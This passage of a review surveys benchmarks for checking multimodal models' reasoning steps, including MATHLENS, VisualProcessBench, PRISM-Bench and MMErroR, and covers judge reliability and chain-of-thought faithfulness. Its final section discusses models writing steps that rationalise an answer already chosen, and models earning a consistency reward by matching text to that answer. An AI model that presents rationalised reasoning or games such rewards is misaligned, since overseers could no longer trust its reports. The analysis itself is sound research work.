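| VL-Rethinker | Reinforcement learning | 41.1% | 35.7% | 37.3% |
| Vision-R1 | Imitation with images | 35.2% | 26.8% | 21.1% |
| | Then reinforcement learning | 48.6% | 36.0% | 39.4% |
| Revisual-R1 | Imitation of text solutions | 62.3% | 39.2% | 41.0% |
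| | Then reinforcement learning | 63.8% | 45.8% | 46.9% |
| OVR | Imitation of text solutions | 66.2% | 38.7% | 42.9% |
| | Then reinforcement learning | 70.4% | 43.7% | 49.9% |

Training on text solutions raised Revisual-R1's accuracy by 6.0 points on diagrams and 23.4 points on the text version. Reinforcement learning then raised it by another 6.6 points on diagrams but only 1.5 points on the text version. An ordinary benchmark would show only the two similar gains on diagrams. The two stages of OVR show a similar pattern, though less clearly in the second stage.

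Chung and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly improves perception when a model already reasons well from text. Revisual-R1's results on the perception questions fit this conclusion. In the second stage, its accuracy rose from 64.0% to 72.0% at identifying quadrilaterals and from 82.3% to 87.8% at reading angle sizes. But the pattern does not hold for every model. VL-Rethinker gained about as much on text as on diagrams, and Vision-R1 gained more on text (13.4 points) than on diagrams (9.2 points) in the second stage.

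More surprisingly, training on text alone also improved perception. Revisual-R1's accuracy on angle sizes rose from 68.1% to 82.3% before any training on new images. Chung and colleagues suggest that the model learned to reconsider its initial reading of an image. They found "Wait" and "But wait" more often in answers that had become correct than in those that were correct all along. This is a correlation, and it might arise because harder questions prompt more of these phrases.

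The model may also have worked out some answers without reading them from the diagram. In one published response to a question about which points lie on a line, it chooses an option partly because it "aligns with typical geometric setups". A model can therefore answer a perception question correctly by guessing how such diagrams usually look, so the tests separate perception from inference less clearly than their names suggest.

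Reinforcement learning mainly reduced the number of problems on which a model failed both the perception questions and the text version. Many of these problems became multimodal-specific errors instead of correct answers. This shift is partly due to the definition, because a wrong answer counts as a multimodal-specific error only if the model passes both the perception questions and the text version.

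Imitation with images barely changed Vision-R1's accuracy on the original diagrams (34.7% before and 34.3% after), but lowered its accuracy on redrawn ones from 33.2% to 26.8%. The model may have become used to the style of published diagrams. Stronger models were also sensitive to irrelevant details. OpenAI's o3 solved 61.4% of the problems with redrawn diagrams but only 49.9% when the diagrams contained one to three extra shapes.

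These comparisons cannot establish what caused the differences, because the released models also differ in their training data and settings. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that a proper test would retrain one model in each way on matched data.

To check that MATHLENS measures something similar to established benchmarks, the researchers compared how eight models ranked on each. The rank correlation was 0.83 with MathVista, 0.86 with MathVerse and 0.67 with MathVision. With only eight models, the 95% confidence interval for the MathVista correlation runs from roughly 0.3 to nearly 1. All eight belong to the Qwen2.5-VL family or derive from it, and the two largest took the top two places on MATHLENS. The correlation suggests that MATHLENS ranks related models much as MathVista does, but it can't validate the division of errors into perception, reasoning and residual, because MathVista doesn't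 divide errors this way.

### Conditions checked by running code

*MM-CondChain* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which models must follow a chain of conditions about an image. To build each chain, a model extracts facts from the image, such as a car's color and position. It writes a condition as a line of code, for example *color == "red" and position == "left"*, and a program runs the line on the stored facts. The condition must be true, and a slightly altered version, with "blue" in place of "red", must be false. Once both checks pass, the model translates both versions into ordinary language and adds the next condition to the chain.

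Each of the 975 items has two versions. In the true version, all the conditions hold and the solver reaches a final multiple-choice question. The false version changes one condition, so the solver has to stop there and answer a different question. The overall measure, path F1, is the harmonic mean of the accuracies on the two versions. A model that always assumes the conditions hold would therefore score zero.

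| Model | Photographs, true version | Photographs, false version | Path F1, photographs | Path F1, charts | Path F1, screenshots | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73.9% | 45.0% | 55.9 | 66.0 | 38.1 | 53.3 |
| GPT-5 | 80.7% | 33.7% | 47.5 | 65.4 | 38.1 | 50.3 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 75.6% | 41.1% | 53.2 | 48.8 | 33.7 | 45.3 |
| GPT-4o | 83.9% | 12.8% | 22.2 | 17.5 | 20.5 | 20.1 |

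GPT-4o did best of these four models on the true versions of the photograph items and worst on the false versions. A benchmark with only the true versions would have rewarded its tendency to treat conditions as true. Longer chains of conditions were also harder. Gemini 3 Flash's F1 on photographs fell from 70.7 with at most two conditions to 47.2 with at most six. The scoring still uses only the chosen option, so a wrong choice may not show which condition the model got wrong.

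Running the code guarantees the inference steps by confirming that each condition is true of the stored facts, but those facts may misdescribe the image. If the extracting model records an orange car as red, the condition "the car is red" passes. Gemini 3 Pro did all the extraction and also checked the facts against the image. *MM-CondChain* describes no human check of the facts, so the accuracy of the perception steps depends on that one model.

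Gemini 3 Pro also ranks first. It leads GPT-5 by 8.4 points on photographs, where the image was its only source for the facts. The two models score almost the same on charts and screenshots, where existing annotations supplied much of the information. We would expect this pattern if some of the answer key contained Gemini's own misreadings. But Gemini may just be better at photographs, and Kimi-K2.5, an unrelated model, also beat GPT-5 on them. Having people check the facts for a sample of the photographs would help distinguish between these explanations.

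### Generated scenes and annotated videos

*Trace* (Alam, 2026) describes an environment with 1,000 tasks in 11 visual domains, including charts, games, geometry and physics. As in CLEVR, a program creates a scene and computes the answer from the same data that it uses to draw the image, so nobody has to extract the facts from the image. One task is to count the cells that a player can reach from the start on a board with blocked cells. The program computes the answer by finding the reachable cells and counting them.

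The environment is mainly a source of training data. After reinforcement learning on 64,000 of its items, two small models improved by averages of 3.5 and 4.1 points across 24 outside benchmarks. The environment stores a record of each computation, but it rewards a model only for its final answer.

*VideoVera* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses computed facts to score the steps as well. It starts from existing annotations of videos, such as the times of actions in a kitchen or the path of a camera through a building. Fixed rules turn these into questions, answers and ordered reference steps. A model has to write its steps in a set format, and a program compares them with the reference by content and order. The program uses no judge or sentence encoder, so a wrong direction or action never counts as a match. Two reviewers who watched the videos for 800 examples found 97.4% of the reference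 traces valid.

On the 1,000-question benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 47.8% of the questions correctly, but only 19.1% with a completely matching trace. About 60% of its correct answers therefore came with at least one missing, extra, wrong or misplaced step. The standard is strict because leaving out a minor step counts as much as misreading the scene, and on route questions the program accepts only the annotated route.

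Ma and colleagues also trained Qwen3-VL-8B with and without rewards for correct steps.

| Training | Correct answers | Correct answer and matching trace |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.9% | 9.3% |
| Rewards for answers only | 52.3% | 22.2% |
| Rewards for answers and steps | 55.8% | 22.9% |

Rewarding the steps added only 0.7 percentage points to the share of fully correct solutions. The model trained without step rewards showed most of the same improvement, perhaps because both models had first been trained to imitate 1,600 examples with reference traces.

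### When sampled answers agree

Most problems have no formal description from which a program could compute the intermediate facts. *TRACE* (Imani, Moon and colleagues, 2026) instead checks whether a model gives the same intermediate answers when it solves a problem several times. TRACE is unrelated to the Trace environment.

TRACE has a model divide each problem into sub-questions and record which ones depend on others. In one physics problem, two resistors have the same length, but resistor Y is twice as wide as resistor X. The problem gives Y's resistance as *R* and asks for the resistance of the combination. The model consistently gave X a resistance of 4*R*, but it sometimes said the two were connected in series, which gives the correct answer of 5*R*, and sometimes in parallel, which gives 4*R*/5. This disagreement showed that the error came from misreading the diagram.

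For each sampled path through the sub-questions, Imani and colleagues compute the path mean consistency, which is the share of paths that agree with that path on a sub-question, averaged over all the sub-questions. On MMMU-Pro questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, GPT-4.1's paths averaged 0.91 when the final answer was correct and 0.79 when it was wrong. Agreement can be high because a question is easy, so they also compare each path with the average for its question. GPT-4.1 reached the right answer on 73.7% of paths where both the question's average and the path's agreement relative to that average were high, and a wrong answer on 80.5% of paths where both were low.

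Checking agreement therefore helps flag errors, but more than a quarter of the paths that looked reliable were still wrong. Answering through sub-questions also lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy on MMMU-Pro from 54.3% to 48.2% before the researchers filtered out poor sets of sub-questions, partly because some sets didn't capture everything needed from the image.

For paths with a wrong final answer, TRACE also reports the first failure step, which is the earliest sub-question where the path differs from the majority. One published example asks for angle A in a figure with a circle centered at O and a line CD tangent to the circle at C. The last column shows the values that follow if A is on the circle and O lies on segment AD.

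| Sub-question | This path | Majority | Value if A, O and D lie on one line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle D | 40° | 40° | 40° |
| Angle OCD | 90° | 90° | 90° |
| Angle COD | 50° | 50° | 50° |
| Angle AOC | 130° | 80° | 130° |
| Angle A | 65° | 25° | 25° |

TRACE marks 130° as the path's first failure, but with this layout 130° is correct and the majority's 80° is wrong. Angles COD and AOC together make a straight line, so AOC is 180° − 50° = 130°. OA and OC are both radii, so the other two angles of triangle AOC are equal, at (180° − 130°)/2 = 25° each. The path fails at the last step, where it halves the wrong angle.

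The published explanation would still fail even if a different layout could make 130° wrong. Imani and colleagues write that angle A is half of angle AOC, which would make it 40° using the majority's 80°, but the majority's final answer is 25°. Most of the sampled paths evidently reached the right answer without deriving it from the 80° they had agreed on.

Another of their examples has the same problem and can be checked without the figure. In triangle ABC, E is the midpoint of AC, and D divides BC so that BD : CD = 2 : 3. The lines AD and BE meet at O, and the area of AOE is 1 more than the area of BOD. The majority correctly puts the area of ABC at 10, and the areas of ABE and ABD at 5 and 4. It also puts the ratio of AOE to BOD at 5 : 4, which Imani and colleagues treat as correct. Because the two areas differ by 1, that ratio would give AOE an area of 5, the same as ABE, but AOE is only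 part of ABE. The true ratio is 15 : 8.

The majority can agree on a false step and still get the right answer, because the sampled paths usually come from one model and can repeat its mistakes. The first failure step is defined only for paths that end in a wrong answer, so it can't be used to find unsound steps that lead to a correct answer. Where a formal description exists, as in FormalGeo-7K, computed values could replace the majority and avoid both problems.

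### Beyond geometry and generated scenes

Controlled tests work best when people can write down every relevant fact in an image, as they can with geometry, simple objects and charts. No one can list every fact in a street photograph or an X-ray. Chung and colleagues built a second set of 107 problems from other fields, including photographs and science questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash drafted the descriptions for this set and people corrected them. The researchers describe the set as less controlled than the geometry problems.

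Two studies of other visual tasks also found that models do better with text than with images. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) used puzzles that require finding a hidden rule. It compared models that saw the puzzles directly with a two-stage method, in which a model described each image separately and then reasoned from the descriptions. A manual review of traces attributed about 80% of the failures to perception. *VisRes Bench* (2025) found that models reasoned well from symbolic descriptions but scored close to chance on most of its tasks when they had to use the images.

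The share of errors due to perception depends on how hard the inference is, so the 80% figure does not apply to other benchmarks. On MATHLENS, o3 still failed about a quarter of the problems when the text supplied every fact.

Like the linked questions in MMEvalPro, a separate perception test cannot show that the model used a fact in the full task. The question "Which angle measures 65°?" also points the model to a label it might overlook when solving the whole problem.

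## Tests of whether models can find a wrong step

When no program can compute the facts in an image, most step-level scoring relies on a step judge, a model that labels each step of a solution right or wrong. MME-CoT, for example, uses GPT-4o. The scores can be no more reliable than the judge, so researchers have tested judges on real solutions with human labels and on solutions with planted errors.

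### Human labels on real solutions

VisualProcessBench, which Wang and colleagues published with VisualPRM, has 2,866 solutions with 26,950 labelled steps. About nine tenths of the questions come from four mathematics benchmarks (MathVerse, MathVision, DynaMath and WeMath), and the rest come from MMMU. The solutions were generated by four of the leading models of 2024. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and QVQ-72B each generated between 825 and 870, and InternVL2.5-78B generated 306.

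The annotators marked 16,585 steps as correct and 7,691 (28.5%) as incorrect. They marked the remaining 2,674 as neutral because these steps contained no reasoning or added nothing. Judges are scored only on the 24,276 steps marked correct or incorrect, of which 31.7% are incorrect.

Earlier tests of this kind used text problems and required the judge to find only the first wrong step. Wang and colleagues ask for every wrong step because newer models sometimes correct themselves. Suppose a model reads the highest bar in the three-bar chart as 36, corrects this to 34, and then reads the lowest bar as 24 instead of 22. A test that stops at the first error would check whether the judge notices the harmless 36, but not the 24 that leads to a wrong answer.

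A step can count as correct even if it builds on an error. One problem asks for the largest sum of two numbers formed from the digits 2, 3, 4 and 5. The solution uses 54 and 32, which the annotators marked as incorrect, since 53 and 42 have a larger sum. They marked the next step, 54 + 32 = 86, as correct because the addition is right. Other projects use different rules. The instructions for training VRPRM, for example, require the judge to reject steps that depend on an uncorrected error. Two competent judges following different rules could therefore disagree about the same step.

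To check the quality of the labels, the researchers reviewed only about a tenth of the solutions. They do not report how often two annotators agreed.

They also do not report how many solutions with a correct final answer contain at least one wrong step, which is the figure most relevant to answer-only scoring. Anyone could calculate it from the released labels and the answer keys of the five source benchmarks.

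### How well models judge the steps

VisualProcessBench scores judges by macro F1, the average of their F1 scores for finding correct steps and for finding incorrect ones. A judge that approves every step would be right on about 68% of them but have a macro F1 of only 41, because it finds no errors. Its micro F1, which pools all the verdicts, would be 68, so macro and micro scores are not comparable. A judge that flips a coin gets a macro F1 of about 48, which Wang and colleagues round to 50.

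All scores in the table are macro F1. The right-hand column comes from the 2026 version of the VRPRM paper by Chen and colleagues.

| Judge | At launch, 2025 | In the 2026 comparison |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 48.0 | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 57.9 | 53.6 |
| GPT-4o | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 60.5 | 57.2 |
| VisualPRM-8B | 62.0 | 62.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 62.3 | 62.3 |
| Athena-PRM | – | 65.9 |
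| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 67.1 |
| EVPV-PRM | – | 67.5 |
| VRPRM | – | 69.2 |

At launch, VisualPRM was about as good as the best proprietary model tested. The top score has since risen by about seven points. The 2026 comparison does not include that year's frontier models, so current models may well do better than 69.2. Small gaps also mean little, because two of the general models scored three to four points lower in the later comparison than at launch, a bigger difference than VRPRM's lead over EVPV-PRM.

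In Wang and colleagues' test, InternVL2.5-8B had an F1 of 76.8 on correct steps and 19.2 on incorrect ones. Together with the step totals, these scores imply that it flagged about 13% of the incorrect steps and about 13% of the correct ones, which is no better than flagging steps at random.

GPT-4o's score of 60.3 on VisualProcessBench is a concern for benchmarks that use the model as a grader. MME-CoT gives GPT-4o a reference solution and a description of the image, which VisualProcessBench does not, so it may judge steps more accurately in MME-CoT. But the VisualProcessBench score suggests that this accuracy would depend heavily on the reference solution.

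Reasoning before judging seems to help. VRPRM first writes an analysis of the whole solution and then labels the steps one at a time. When it labelled all the steps at once without the analysis, its score fell from 69.2 to 65.5. But reasoning is not enough by itself. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the model from which VRPRM was trained, scored 42.5 with the same procedure, about the same as a judge that approves every step.

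### Choosing among several answers

A step judge can also help choose an answer. VisualPRM, for example, picked one of eight solutions by average step score. If this works better than other ways of choosing, the step scores must contain some information about which answers are right.

Wang and colleagues used a judge to choose among eight attempts from each of six solvers on seven benchmarks. Compared with a single attempt, average accuracy rose by between 3.7 points (Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 41.4% to 45.1%) and 8.9 points (InternVL2.5-26B, from 36.9% to 45.8%). Much of the gain comes from having eight attempts, since a simple majority vote accounts for 6.0 of the 8.4 points gained by InternVL2.5-8B and 3.7 of the 8.0 gained by MiniCPM-V2.6. The judge added the remaining 2.4 and 4.3 points, respectively.

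In a test with InternVL2.5-8B, choosing solutions by their average step score gave 41.1%, slightly more than the 40.4% from choosing by their lowest step score, even though a single wrong step can ruin a solution. Noisy scores could explain this, because one wrongly low score can cause a good solution to be rejected under the lowest-score rule but has less effect on an average.

More recent evidence is weaker. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, 2026) trained a standard step judge on a later version of VisualPRM's data and used it to choose among 16 solutions by a newer solver, InternVL3-8B. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 54.96% with the judge and 54.32% with a majority vote, and the vote did better on two of the four. They also found that such judges score solutions by weaker models too highly. The training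 labels record how often a fairly strong model could finish a solution correctly from a given step, and a weaker model succeeds less often from the same point. Their own method, which combines several estimates and favours the lower ones, reached 56.50%.

Chen and colleagues report much larger gains for VRPRM, between 21.8 and 23.4 points for three solvers with eight attempts each, compared with 3.8 to 6.4 points for VisualPRM. It is unclear why a seven-point lead in judging steps would more than triple the gains. VRPRM saw the correct answers during training, although Chen and colleagues state that it did not see them during testing on VisualProcessBench. Gains of this size need to be replicated by another team before anyone relies on them.

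### Finding one planted error

Human labels are expensive, and people can disagree about them. Researchers who plant an error themselves know where it is. *PRISM-Bench* (Qian, Wan and colleagues, 2025) planted errors in solutions to 1,044 visual puzzles from an exercise book. OpenAI's o3 first rewrote the book's solution to each puzzle as numbered steps. Then, given a randomly chosen step and one of 24 kinds of error, it left the earlier steps unchanged, rewrote the chosen step to contain the error, and continued coherently from there. Annotators checked that the location of the error was clear.

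Each model is given a puzzle and a flawed solution, is told that the solution contains an error, and has to name the first wrong step. The table shows how often each model named the right step, overall and for three of the seven groups of errors. The last column gives the share of the puzzles each model could solve itself.

| Model | First wrong step found | Visual and spatial errors | Errors in the order or choice of steps | Over- or under-generalization | Puzzles solved |
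|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-R1V3-38B | 62.3% | 62.5% | 51.5% | 71.9% | 26.9% |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 58.1% | 46.5% | 59.2% | 77.0% | 26.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.0% | 42.4% | 58.0% | 67.4% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5 | 52.6% | 54.2% | 43.8% | 61.5% | 37.7% |
| o3 | 47.9% | 53.5% | 36.7% | 51.1% | 25.0% |

Of the eight models that found the most errors, five had the most difficulty with visual and spatial errors, such as overlooking a decisive detail or naming the wrong part of the image. The other three had the most difficulty with errors in the order or choice of steps. These include irrelevant insertions and swapped steps, so some of the planted "errors" may not be false statements. Errors of generalizing too far or not far enough were the easiest for four of the eight models.

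o3 found fewer than half of the errors it had written. It had the correct solution and the location of the error when it wrote them, but it had to find them without that help.

Solving puzzles and finding errors in solutions are related but distinct skills. Across 21 models, the rank correlation between the two was 0.62. GPT-5 solved the most puzzles but came sixth at finding errors, while Skywork-R1V3 found the most errors despite solving only about a quarter of the puzzles. Checking a solution may be easier than finding one. The wording may also give some errors away. In a puzzle about folded paper, the statement that two creases are not parallel was changed to "effectively, they are parallel for our purposes". A reader could suspect that wording without seeing the image. Running the test without the images would show how often this happens.

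Models often noticed that something was wrong but blamed the wrong step. When only the final choice was wrong, they tended to blame correct earlier steps. When a solution overlooked a small visual detail, they often blamed a later step where the contradiction was more obvious. They also confused the step that derives a rule with the step that applies it. These mistakes matter little for rejecting a bad solution but a great deal when the judge's labels are used to calculate step precision or train a model.

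Another benchmark, PRMBench-V, covers nine types of error for each of 907 questions, or 8,163 cases in all. *Benchmarking Fine-Grained Error Detection in Multimodal Reasoning*, which introduces it, reports that the best process reward models for images and text identified errors with only about 30% accuracy.

### Naming the kind of error

*MMErroR* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests models on identifying what kind of error a solution contains, instead of where it is. GPT-5 wrote solutions with exactly one error each for questions from MMMU, MathVista, MathVerse, ScienceQA and AI2D. Twenty experts inspected 10,000 of these in three rounds and discarded any whose error was ambiguous or could belong to more than one category. After a further check of the writing, 1,997 remained.

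The errors fall into four categories: misreading the image (636 cases), applying wrong background knowledge (880), misunderstanding the question (247), and making a faulty inference or calculation (234). The model chooses one of the four, and in a second version of the test it can also answer that there is no error.

| Solver | Type of error named correctly | With "no error" as an option |
|---|---|---|
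| Human experts, high and low results | 89.5% and 76.2% | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 66.65% | 61.39% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.30% | 58.54% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61.04% | 55.18% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 43.01% | 36.91% |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 39.46% | 18.13% |

Shi and colleagues report a score of 23.45% for random choice, but a model that always answered "wrong background knowledge" would score 44.1%. Three of the 12 models scored lower than that. Gemini's 66.65% is well above the 44.1% baseline but about ten points below the lower of the two human results.

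Every chain in MMErroR contains an error, so a model is not penalized for never choosing "no error." The benchmark therefore cannot measure how often a model objects to a sound chain, which matters for grading. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the second version as a stress test of sensitivity to errors.

GPT-5 was also instructed to end every flawed solution with a wrong answer. A model can therefore detect that a solution is flawed by solving the question itself and comparing answers, without checking any steps. MMErroR does not include flawed solutions that end in the right answer, which are the cases that answer-only scoring misses.

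Being able to solve a question seems to help a model name the type of error. Shi and colleagues took 200 questions where GPT-5.2 had correctly named the type of error and 200 where it had not, then asked it the original questions. It answered 87.0% of the first set correctly and 71.5% of the second. For LLaMA-4-Maverick, the difference was only 2.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

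They also tested whether information about an error helps a model answer. On another 200 questions, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 82.5% when it was given the flawed solution, 84.0% when it was also told which step was wrong, and 90.5% when it was told the type of error instead. Being told that a solution misreads the image apparently helps a model more than being told that step 3 is wrong. With 200 questions, however, only the 8-point gain from giving the error type is clearly more than noise.

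### Choosing the sound chain

*MM-CoT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) asks a model which of several short chains of events fits an image or video. Each chain has a starting condition, an intermediate event and an outcome. For a photograph of a dog in a swimming pool, a sound chain might be that the dog jumps in, water splashes up and the people at the edge get wet. A wrong chain is either visually inconsistent, such as one that mentions a child who is not there, or illogical, such as one in which the people get wet before the splash. The benchmark has about 5,600 image items, each with three wrong chains, and 2,100 video items, each with four.

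| Solver | Images, single-step | Images, multi-step | Videos, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.6% | 79.8% | 82.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.1% | 47.8% | 25.4% |
| GPT-5 | 63.6% | 44.6% | 19.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.8% | 43.9% | 17.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.0% | 40.2% | 32.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6.3% | 4.1% | 11.7% |

People did far better than the models, especially on videos. But many of the models' scores are implausibly low. Picking one of four chains at random would give 25% on images, and one of five would give 20% on videos. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 6.3% on the simpler image task, and five models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored exactly 0% on the hardest videos. A model that chose one chain for each item would almost never score that low by chance over hundreds of items. Refusals, unreadable answers or a stricter scoring rule than the paper describes could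 explain these scores.

The same problem affects the test without images. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 19.5% to 0.2% without the videos, and human accuracy fell from 82.6% to 4.4%. Chen and colleagues conclude that solvers cannot rule out the wrong chains from the text alone. Scores so far below chance may instead mean that the solvers declined to answer.

Chen and colleagues also classified 100 failures from each of Qwen2.5-VL-72B and GPT-5 across the image and video tasks. On images, the most common failure was choosing a chain that repeats what is in the scene without moving the story forward (42% for Qwen and 54% for GPT-5). On videos, the models most often mistook a visible but irrelevant feature for a cause (34% and 44%). When GPT-5 reasoned step by step before choosing, its score on the simpler image task rose from 63.6% to 71.6%, but reasoning first made little difference in PRISM-Bench.

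### What false alarms do to a grade

Suppose a judge has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging each sound step, independently of the others, and a grader rejects any solution with a flagged step. A sound ten-step solution then passes with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so the grader rejects about 40% of such solutions. The table gives the share of sound solutions rejected at other error rates and lengths.

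| Sound steps wrongly flagged | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |

A judge that sometimes flags correct steps can badly distort an estimate of how many correct answers rest on flawed reasoning. Assume that 20% of a model's ten-step solutions with correct answers contain one wrong step, and that the judge flags 70% of wrong steps and 5% of correct ones. It will flag 81% of the flawed solutions, sometimes for the wrong reason, and 40% of the sound ones. The benchmark would then report flawed reasoning in 48% of the solutions, more than twice the true rate, and two thirds of the flagged solutions would be sound.

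Rejecting a solution only when the judge flags at least two steps would lower the share of sound solutions rejected from 40% to 9%, but it would catch only 28% of the solutions with a single wrong step. A better option is to measure the judge's error rates on a sample with human labels and use them to correct the total. This gives a reasonable estimate for the whole benchmark, though it does not show which flagged solutions are sound.

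A judge whose false alarms cluster in a few difficult solutions will reject fewer sound solutions than the table suggests. Long or unusual solutions may be especially likely to trigger several false alarms.

A macro F1 score does not show how often a judge flags correct steps. On VisualProcessBench, a judge that catches 40% of wrong steps and flags 5% of correct ones would score about 69, and so would one that catches 65% of wrong steps and flags 25% of correct ones. The first would reject 40% of correct ten-step solutions and the second 94%. Anyone using a judge for grading therefore needs to know both the share of wrong steps it catches and the share of correct steps it flags.

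Tests of whether models can find a wrong step need sound steps as well as flawed ones. VisualProcessBench and PerceptionProcessBench have both. Ong, Pala and colleagues (2025) introduced PerceptionProcessBench in *Training Vision-Language Process Reward Models for Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Reasoning*. It contains 1,000 correct descriptions of puzzle images and 1,000 copies in which GPT-4.1 changed one small detail.

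### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

Tests with planted errors put one error in each flawed solution, but real flawed solutions often contain several. Solutions in VisualProcessBench have an average of 2.7 wrong steps, and the flawed ones average more, since some solutions have none. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes in real solutions often build on each other. A solution with several wrong steps is easier to reject than one with a single error, but harder to label completely.

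The mix of errors also differs between studies. Misread images account for 32% of the errors in MMErroR. Ong and colleagues had GPT-4.1 solve questions about images and used o4-mini to check the steps, and 86% of the errors they recorded were in perception. That figure is probably too high for most benchmarks, because more than two thirds of their examples come from RAVEN, a set of abstract visual puzzles. GPT-4.1 also had to describe the image before reasoning about it, and they discarded everything after the first wrong step, so they did not count later reasoning errors. In the expert analysis of GPT-4V's mistakes on MMMU, perception accounted for 35%, close to MMErroR's share, but faulty reasoning accounted for 26%, more than twice its share in MMErroR.

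The selection process may also make planted errors unusually clear. MMErroR's experts threw out ambiguous cases, and PRISM-Bench's annotators required each error's location to be unmistakable. This makes the answer keys more reliable, but borderline cases are common in real solutions, as physicians' disagreements over GPT-4V's image descriptions showed.

The results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B suggest that the difference between planted and real errors matters. It was better than GPT-5 at finding planted errors in PRISM-Bench, but its macro F1 on the real solutions in VisualProcessBench was 51.0, barely better than guessing. In PRISM-Bench, the model is also told that there is an error and only has to locate it, an advantage it wouldn't have when grading a real solution. Success with planted errors is therefore weak evidence that a model can be trusted as a grader.

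Real model solutions go out of date as test material. The errors in VisualProcessBench come from 2024 models, and a judge that recognizes them may miss the subtler mistakes of newer models. The most useful test for grading would use recent solutions with correct final answers, some with sound reasoning and some with flawed reasoning, and have people label every step.

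## Whether the written steps produce the answer

Checking a model's written steps can show that they are correct and support the answer, but not that the model used them to reach it. Suppose a model answers the question about the three-bar chart by writing, "The highest bar reaches 34. The lowest bar reaches 22. 34 minus 22 is 12." A perfect step judge would approve this trace because every step is true and the answer follows. But the model could have selected 12 before writing anything, perhaps because of a pattern in the answer options, and then written steps to fit.

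Faithfulness is whether the written steps reflect what determined the model's answer. It is separate from soundness. A model that misreads the bars as 36 and 24, subtracts, and accurately reports doing so has written a faithful trace with two false steps. Faithfulness also differs from the visual faithfulness that Uppaal and colleagues measured, which only requires a sentence to match the image.

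Researchers cannot tell whether a trace is faithful just by reading it, so they change the trace, the question or the image and see whether the answer or the explanation changes.

### Putting false steps into the trace

The most direct intervention is to write a false step into the model's reasoning and let the model continue. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) did this in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, using five open models that other teams had trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B by reinforcement learning. The questions test simple skills such as counting objects or judging which of two things is closer to the camera. For the question "Is the lamp above the table?", they would start the model's reasoning with the false claim that the image shows the lamp is not above the table, while the model could still see the image.

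A false opening statement lowered accuracy substantially, and adding "but I think" after it recovered much of the loss. A true opening statement raised accuracy. The written steps therefore influence the answer, at least in the models tested.

But the answer often didn't follow from the written steps. In one case, the planted text placed some yellow apples at the top of the picture. The model SpaceR repeated this, writing that the apples were "in the top box", but then gave the correct answer, "bottom right". Answer-only scoring would give this response full credit. A step judge would reject the trace, but the apples' true position evidently influenced the answer in a way the trace doesn't show.

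To count such cases, Zhao and colleagues had a language model, Qwen3-32B, judge whether the conclusion of each trace agreed with the final answer. They call this agreement faithfulness, but acknowledge that the term usually means something stronger. People then judged 600 outputs from two of the models, a third of them without planted text. The human judges found that trace and answer agreed in 70.8% of the outputs, and the automatic judge agreed with them 91.8% of the time. The remaining 29% includes wrong answers, so it does not measure how often correct answers contradict their traces.

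The models that best resisted the false text also had traces and answers that disagreed most often, even when nobody had tampered with the reasoning. This may be because they answer mainly from the image, which makes them harder to mislead with text but also makes their written reasoning a poorer guide to how they got the answer.

If a trace's conclusion differs from the final answer, that is good evidence that something else decided the answer. A match is much weaker evidence that the trace produced the answer, because a rationalization would also match. Zhao and colleagues found that consistency between trace and answer tended to fall as reinforcement learning raised accuracy, and that rewarding consistency restored it. However, a model can earn that reward by making its text match an answer it has already chosen.

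In another condition, Zhao and colleagues replaced the reasoning with one empty remark, so that the model had to answer immediately. On four of the five main benchmarks, this changed no model's accuracy by more than 2.3 points. On the fifth, whose questions are meant to require at least two reasoning steps, two models improved by 5 and 6 points. The models' confidence in their answers fell, but the written steps were mostly unnecessary for answering questions this simple correctly.

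Four proprietary models (o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro) lost less accuracy to the false reasoning, and their traces agreed with their answers more often. This comparison is less reliable than it looks because the researchers couldn't write into these models' own reasoning. They instead required the models to show reasoning in the reply, beginning with the false statement, and the models may have worked out the answer privately first.

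A planted step also has a more general weakness because the model didn't write it. If the answer changes, the model may be deferring to the text it was given rather than relying on its own reasoning. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) argues that such deference dominates in medical vision-language models and that earlier tests did not control for it. The planted step may also simply disrupt the model's output. When Zhao and colleagues asked SpaceR to draw a box around an object and planted a wrong location in its reasoning, the overlap between its boxes and the correct ones fell by 80%. Yet the box moved in the suggested direction in only 45% of cases, so following the false location can't easily account for the whole drop.

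Deleting steps avoids adding text the model didn't write. *Be Faithful When Response* (2026) takes a trace with a correct answer, removes one unit of reasoning, and returns the rest to the model with the image and question. It repeats this for every unit and counts how often the answer becomes wrong. A wrong answer shows that the removed unit mattered in the shortened trace. An answer that stays correct is ambiguous, because the model may have recovered the missing information from the image. For example, without the sentence "The lowest bar reaches 22", it can read the bar again, even if it relied on that sentence the first time.

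### Stopping the trace early

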